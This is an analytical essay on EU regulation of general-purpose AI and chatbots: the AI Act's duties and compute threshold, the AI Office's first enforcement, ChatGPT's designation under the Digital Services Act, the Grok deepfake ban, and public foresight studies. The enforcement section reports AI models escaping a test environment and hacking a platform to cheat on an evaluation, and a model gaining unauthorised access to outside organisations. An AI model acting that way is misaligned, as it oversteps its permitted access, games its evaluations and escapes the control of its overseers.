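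Article 53 does not require a provider to credit the authors whose work it used, either in the summary or in the model's answers.

The Act does not require payment either. A large publisher can object and then offer a licence, and the summary may help it find companies worth approaching. An illustrator with a small website has the same right to object but is unlikely to get a deal. The Act therefore partly addresses the concerns about knowledge and permission, but leaves credit and payment to the market and copyright law.

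### The risks that providers must assess

Article 55 requires providers in the higher tier to assess systemic risks, but the list of those risks is in the Code of Practice. The AI Act Service Desk reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

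- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large groups or important decision-makers believe or do.

Providers also have to look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives examples. Privacy is one example, so a provider has to consider it but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate", or invent facts, as a trait that can contribute to a systemic risk. But neither factual error nor overreliance, such as a judge trusting ChatGPT on a point of law, is one of the four risks.

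Cybersecurity and disinformation are the essay's concerns that come closest to the Code's mandatory list of risks, and the Code covers both narrowly. The four risks on the list are mostly catastrophes that a very capable model could help cause, even with few users. Helberger and Diakopoulos were more concerned with ordinary faults that do damage because millions of people encounter them every day, and the Code gives providers much less guidance on these.

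Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the companies that develop the models help define the risks they have to control, and he expects them to favour risks they can measure by technical means. His example is the Code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights from the mandatory list to a list "for potential consideration". The final Code is somewhat firmer, because providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but it still separates the mandatory risks from the rest. There is arguably no good test for how much a chatbot weakens privacy across a continent, whereas evaluators can at least check whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack.

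### Is computing power the right trigger?

Carey objects to the threshold of 10^25 operations because it does not specify which risks the law is meant to prevent. A smaller model built into critical infrastructure might be dangerous while a larger one is harmless. He considers the broader test circular because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as those models do. He also writes that one million registered end users can indicate high impact, but Annex XIII contains no such number.

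Gstrein and colleagues find the criteria vague in one paragraph of Article 51 and "overly precise" in the next. They suspect that legislators stopped considering technical details and gave the authorities what they needed to start investigating the biggest models. They are more positive about the law as a whole, which they see as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, provided the authorities can enforce it.

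The CERRE paper raises the more technical objection that developers can now improve models in ways the threshold captures poorly. In distillation, for instance, a large model trains a smaller one, which may inherit much of the risk while staying below 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model counts as part of the original only if the same company made both. Meyers and colleagues suggest using the number of users instead, since risk grows with the number of people exposed. They consider this measure imperfect but easier to apply and harder to manipulate. Amazon and Microsoft were among the paper's supporters, though a test based on users would be unlikely to exempt companies of their size.

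The main argument for basing the duties on computing power is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Outsiders can also verify the figure. More capable models have tended to use more computing power, and they are likely to attract more users and do more damage if misused. Users can be counted only after launch, so duties based on their number would start once a product was already popular. Helberger and Diakopoulos had themselves objected to duties that come too late. A count of users would also miss the large model in the example above, which could help one engineer build a weapon.

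For these reasons the threshold seems defensible as a first filter for dangerous capabilities. It is a poor filter for harm from mass use, and Annex XIII makes up for this only if the Commission is willing to designate popular models below the threshold. Chapter V would be closer to the essay's proposal if a fixed number of end users created a separate presumption.

Carey also describes a "blind spot" between models and systems. The duties on systemic risk apply only to the model provider, while a company that builds a product on the model may have only transparency duties, unless the product is high-risk. This matters most when the provider and the builder are different companies. OpenAI supplies both ChatGPT and its underlying model, and Article 55 requires it to assess risks from the model's use, which must include use through ChatGPT. A start-up that builds a companion app on OpenAI's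 model has no such duty, although it knows far more about the app's users than OpenAI does.

### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, providers had to comply, but the Commission could not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

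The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests indicate that the AI Office now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. Higher-tier providers were also asked about Article 55. A Spanish technology blog, in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), reports that there were more than thirty recipients and that some questions concerned copyright, aimed especially at companies that had not published a training summary. If that is right, the part of the law closest to extraction fairness was among the first the AI Office tried to enforce.

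The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that these companies can report a model provider they believe has broken Articles 53 to 55. A company that can't get proper documentation from a provider can therefore complain to the AI Office and doesn't have to rely only on its contract.

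Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made supervision more urgent. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

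In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

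Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, which could exempt a model that escapes during testing. But Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks from a model's development. The case for coverage is stronger if the model involved, or an earlier version of it, was already on sale in the EU. There is no sign so far that the Commission has fined anyone or restricted a model under these rules.

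Helberger and Diakopoulos feared that the number of cases would cause a "melt-down" of regulators. According to Stan, the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, roughly one for each company that reportedly received a request in August. That is few people to examine models whose developers employ thousands. But Chapter V reduces the load because the AI Office supervises a few dozen model providers instead of millions of uses. Meyers and colleagues expect the number of providers in the higher tier to remain manageable. Central supervision also avoids a weakness that Gstrein and colleagues see in EU data protection law, which depended heavily on the Irish authority because many American technology companies have their European base in Ireland.

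The AI Office has not been overwhelmed by its cases, but it has had its powers for only four months and has mostly asked questions. Sending thirty companies a questionnaire takes far less expertise than testing one model that can break out of its test environment. The many everyday cases, such as employers using a chatbot to rank applicants, will mostly go to national authorities, and only once the postponed high-risk rules apply.

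## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with the ordinary harm a popular chatbot might cause its users, which the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models barely address. In 2023 Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested giving providers of very large generative models a monitoring duty like the one in Article 34 of the DSA. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under Article 34 by classifying it as a search engine.

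### A duty to look for risks

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that services with the widest reach have the most potential to affect people. Providers of these platforms and search engines must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from a service's design, functioning or use. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

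Each assessment has to cover four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, media pluralism and non-discrimination;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

This list names things to protect, whereas Annex III of the AI Act names uses of AI. In 2022, legislators could therefore include elections without knowing that people would soon ask chatbots about candidates. The provider has to work out how its own service might do harm.

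Article 35 then requires the provider to reduce the risks it has found. For example, it can change the service's design, algorithms or advertising system, or check users' ages. An independent auditor examines the provider's compliance every year. According to Search Engine Journal, fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, twice the percentage that the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models.

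A weakness of this system is that the company writes the first account of its own risks. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national authorities, must publish a yearly report on the "most prominent and recurrent" risks, in the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A critique of the Board's first report, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), calls it largely "a descriptive compilation of outputs" that fails to deliver the DSA's risk-based approach. Compiling what companies report won't reveal a risk that all of them have missed, and a focus on recurrent risks may leave out new ones.

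### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The DSA has no category for chatbots. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It counts as a search engine because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web. A Commission source gave a similar reason earlier in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, saying that ChatGPT can direct people to a website if they ask for one. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is.

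OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly EU users over the six months to the end of March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the three services have four months to comply, so the additional duties begin in January 2027. The designation does not mean that OpenAI has broken any rules.

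The Commission was fairly slow to bring ChatGPT under the DSA. OpenAI reported 120 million monthly users in October 2025, and the Commission took another ten months to decide. ChatGPT will have been available for more than four years by the time the duties begin. Article 34 does not require legislators to foresee a particular danger, but the Commission must first decide what kind of service it is dealing with.

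### Chats that do not search the web

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Someone who asks which documents to bring to a polling station will probably get an answer based on a web search, but a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every evening for a month may never trigger a search. Yet the Commission's announcement says OpenAI must assess risks to minors and mental well-being, which seem much more relevant to the teenager.

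The DSA's definition of a search engine requires it to cover "in principle, all websites". A conversation in which the model uses only what it learned in training does not fit this definition well. Article 34 also covers risks from a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for including such conversations by treating the chat function as one of these systems. They work at AWO, a Brussels agency that advises on technology policy, and argued in 2023 for designating ChatGPT as a search engine.

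Vermeulen and Lemoine leave open whether the Commission will ever designate ChatGPT's chat function in its own right. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they consider this consistent with earlier designations such as Snapchat's. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service, so the comparison could equally support separating search from chat.

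On a narrow reading, "related systems" are those that help produce search results, such as the software that selects and ranks sources. The teenager's conversations would then fall outside Article 34, because any harm would not come from searching. A broader reading would include the whole chatbot, since the same model answers in the same window and often determines whether a search is run. The broader reading seems more workable, because under the narrow one OpenAI could reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often, and users would not know which of their conversations the law covered. Still, the DSA regulates particular kinds of service, and OpenAI could object that the Commission counted only search users and called ChatGPT a search engine.

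Even if the "related systems" argument fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to extend to the underlying model, because its training and design affect the quality of the information people get. They also want OpenAI to examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of news publishers, because media pluralism is one of the rights named in Article 34. Such an assessment would cover much of how ChatGPT answers questions about the news, but not necessarily a private conversation about loneliness.

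### What changes for end users

The AI Act mostly guarantees private individuals that they will be told a chatbot is a machine. The DSA also requires the provider to consider how the service affects them, regardless of its intended purpose or the computing power used to train the model. Suppose ChatGPT searches the web and gives millions of people the same wrong advice about a medicine. Answering such questions is not in itself a high-risk use under Annex III of the AI Act, and factual error is not among the four risks that the Act's Code of Practice always requires model providers to assess. But Article 34 of the DSA covers risks to public health, so OpenAI would have to assess the risk and reduce it.

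A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. OpenAI will now have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and keep a public archive of the ads. If it uses a system that recommends content, it must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user.

Outside researchers also gain access to data. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by the authorities can request data to study systemic risks, as the DSA defines them, or to check whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. Article 40(12) gives other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to publicly accessible data on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news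 sites. AlgorithmWatch could now try to investigate ChatGPT in the same way.

These rules protect users as a group but give individuals few ways to contest an answer. Some of the DSA's protections, including the internal complaint procedure, the ban on manipulative design and the ban on targeting minors with ads based on profiling, apply only to online platforms. Reddit and Roblox have to follow them, but ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not by itself make them apply to ChatGPT. Hacker, Engel and Mauer's 2023 proposal to let people report illegal output from generative models has therefore not become law through the designation alone.

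Other popular chatbots may not be subject to the DSA's risk duties. A homework app with 100 million EU users would be large enough for Article 34, but it would probably be neither a search engine nor an online platform if it never searched the web or let users share content publicly. Helberger and Diakopoulos had wanted the monitoring duty to depend on the size of a generative model, but ChatGPT now has that duty because OpenAI added web search.

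### Grok and the new prohibition

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. X was already a very large online platform under the DSA, and on 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over the images. One question was whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions, as Article 34 requires.

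The AI Act had no specific ban on systems that make such images. Its main rule on deep fakes required labelling, which does little to help the person in the picture. The AI Omnibus then added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal.

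This supports Helberger and Diakopoulos's view that fixed lists lag behind, since legislators added the ban only after people had suffered the harm on a large scale. But the problem was foreseeable. People had been making pornographic deep fakes for years, and in 2024 the EU had adopted a directive requiring member states to make sharing them a crime. Legislators knew about the danger but had not put it on the AI Act's list of banned practices.

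Eleven months is also fast for EU legislation, so the episode shows that legislators can update a list quickly when they agree on the harm. They were somewhat lucky that the Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 for other reasons, which let Parliament and the Council add the ban to a law they were already negotiating. There may be no suitable law under negotiation when the next danger emerges.

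The DSA allowed the Commission to act within weeks, without new legislation. However, X had been subject to Article 34 since 2023, and that did not stop the images from spreading. An investigation can also take years. A general duty to assess risks seems the better starting point for an unexpected harm on a large service, but it depends on the company assessing them honestly. A ban is clearer when a harm is well understood and almost never acceptable, and it also applies to small "undressing" apps that will never have 45 million users.

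### Asking people which harms they foresee

Companies assessing their risks and legislators drafting bans both have to imagine harms before they happen. After the essay, Helberger and Diakopoulos worked with Kimon Kieslich, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, to involve people outside the companies. The three researchers asked these people to write short stories about how generative AI might affect their lives in five years.

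The first large study, *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), was about the news. In August and September 2023, the researchers collected 156 stories from people in the EU, a third each from news consumers, content creators and technology developers. Participants had to type at least 1,000 characters and could not paste text into the form. The researchers removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed several signs of having been written by AI, then sorted the harms in the remaining 119 into ten themes and fifty specific impacts.

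Nearly every story described some loss of media quality, such as errors or sensationalism. Economic harm was the other main theme, and job loss was one of the most common harms in all three groups. Mainly news consumers raised addiction, mental harm and other effects on well-being, while developers were the most likely to mention hacking. This supports the researchers' argument that a company's own staff would miss some of the harms that matter to others. Job loss, for instance, does not clearly fit any of the risks in Article 34.

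Fake news was also a central topic in every group. In the essay, Helberger and Diakopoulos had criticised Parliament for treating inauthentic content as the main danger, but their own respondents had much the same worry. Kieslich and colleagues note that disinformation and job losses were already prominent in public debate. The method may therefore partly collect fears people picked up from the news. Nobody mentioned AI's environmental impact, which experts often raise, although the instructions had asked only about the news environment.

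Participants also considered whether a duty to disclose AI-made content, based on Article 52 of the draft AI Act, would change their stories. Among developers, 44% expected the duty to be highly effective, compared with 39% of news consumers and 34% of content creators. Creators were the most sceptical, and 29% thought it would not work at all. Some participants expected readers to get used to the labels, as smokers do with warnings on cigarette packets. Others pointed out that people who spread fake news on purpose would not label it.

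#### Testing the transparency rule

In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, working without Helberger, tested Article 50, the final version of the rule. This time GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote the stories. It produced three for each of the fifty impacts and rewrote each one as if Article 50 were in force. The researchers kept the 117 pairs, covering 39 impacts, in which the story showed the intended harm. They asked 234 people in the United States to rate both versions on five-point scales.

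The average severity rating was 3.66 for the original stories and 0.38 points lower for the rewritten ones. The improvement was clearest for copyright, at 0.89 points, but ratings also improved significantly for labour, political harms and trust in the media, among others. The researchers found no significant effect for education, security or social cohesion. Media fatigue seemed slightly worse with the rule, perhaps because labels give readers one more thing to think about.

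The study is better evidence of how convincing GPT-4's stories were than of whether Article 50 works. In one story, an AI-generated scandal forces a political candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the scandal carries a label and readers pay attention to the fact-checkers. Participants in the 2023 study disagreed about whether readers notice labels, but GPT-4 wrote a story in which they do, which favours the rule. The raters also disagreed widely about the stories. A later paper by the same group reports their average agreement as 0.07, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

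*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), to which Helberger and Diakopoulos both contributed, looks for combinations of measures against political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed the measures and rated how much they wanted them, and the researchers estimated the costs. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone allow more than two billion combinations, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most successful candidates. They had a language model estimate how severe people would find each rewritten story.

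When the program considered only harm reduction, it chose eleven measures on average, some of which the researchers judged legally or technically impossible. When it weighed harm reduction, cost and public support equally, it usually chose one or two. The long packages lowered estimated severity by 1.76 points and the short ones by 1.28, so a few cheap and popular measures achieved much of the effect. But Barnett and colleagues state that they measured perceived harm, not actual harm, and they present the method as a way to decide which policies are worth testing properly.

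#### Legal advice from a chatbot

The essay had mentioned a judge who used ChatGPT for a ruling. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) returned to the subject of law, using 100 stories about legal conflicts collected in March and April 2025. Four groups contributed 25 stories each: EU citizens, EU legal professionals, US citizens and US legal professionals. AI errors and other technical limits were the most common risk in every group. European legal professionals described the widest range of risks and American legal professionals the narrowest. European citizens mentioned the fewest benefits.

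In one story, an AI tool summarises an asylum seeker's declaration and leaves out important facts. A paralegal trusts the summary, and the client loses the case. Under the AI Act, using AI to help a judge interpret facts or apply the law is high-risk, but using the same tool in a lawyer's office is not. Kieslich and colleagues question this line because their participants expected serious harm on both sides of it. The line is reasonably defensible, because a judge's decision is binding and a court can sometimes correct a lawyer's mistake. But the asylum story is a good counterexample, because a court cannot easily correct an omission it never hears about.

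One hundred stories cannot show how often such mistakes happen, because participants were asked to invent a future. A harm that appears in thirty stories may be rarer than one that appears in none. The samples were also small and unrepresentative, and the 2023 participants were mostly white and well educated. The stories are more useful for deciding what to look for. A vetted researcher could start from the asylum case and request data from OpenAI on how often ChatGPT leaves out important facts when it summarises legal documents. OpenAI might answer that summarising a document involves no web search and so falls outside the designation.
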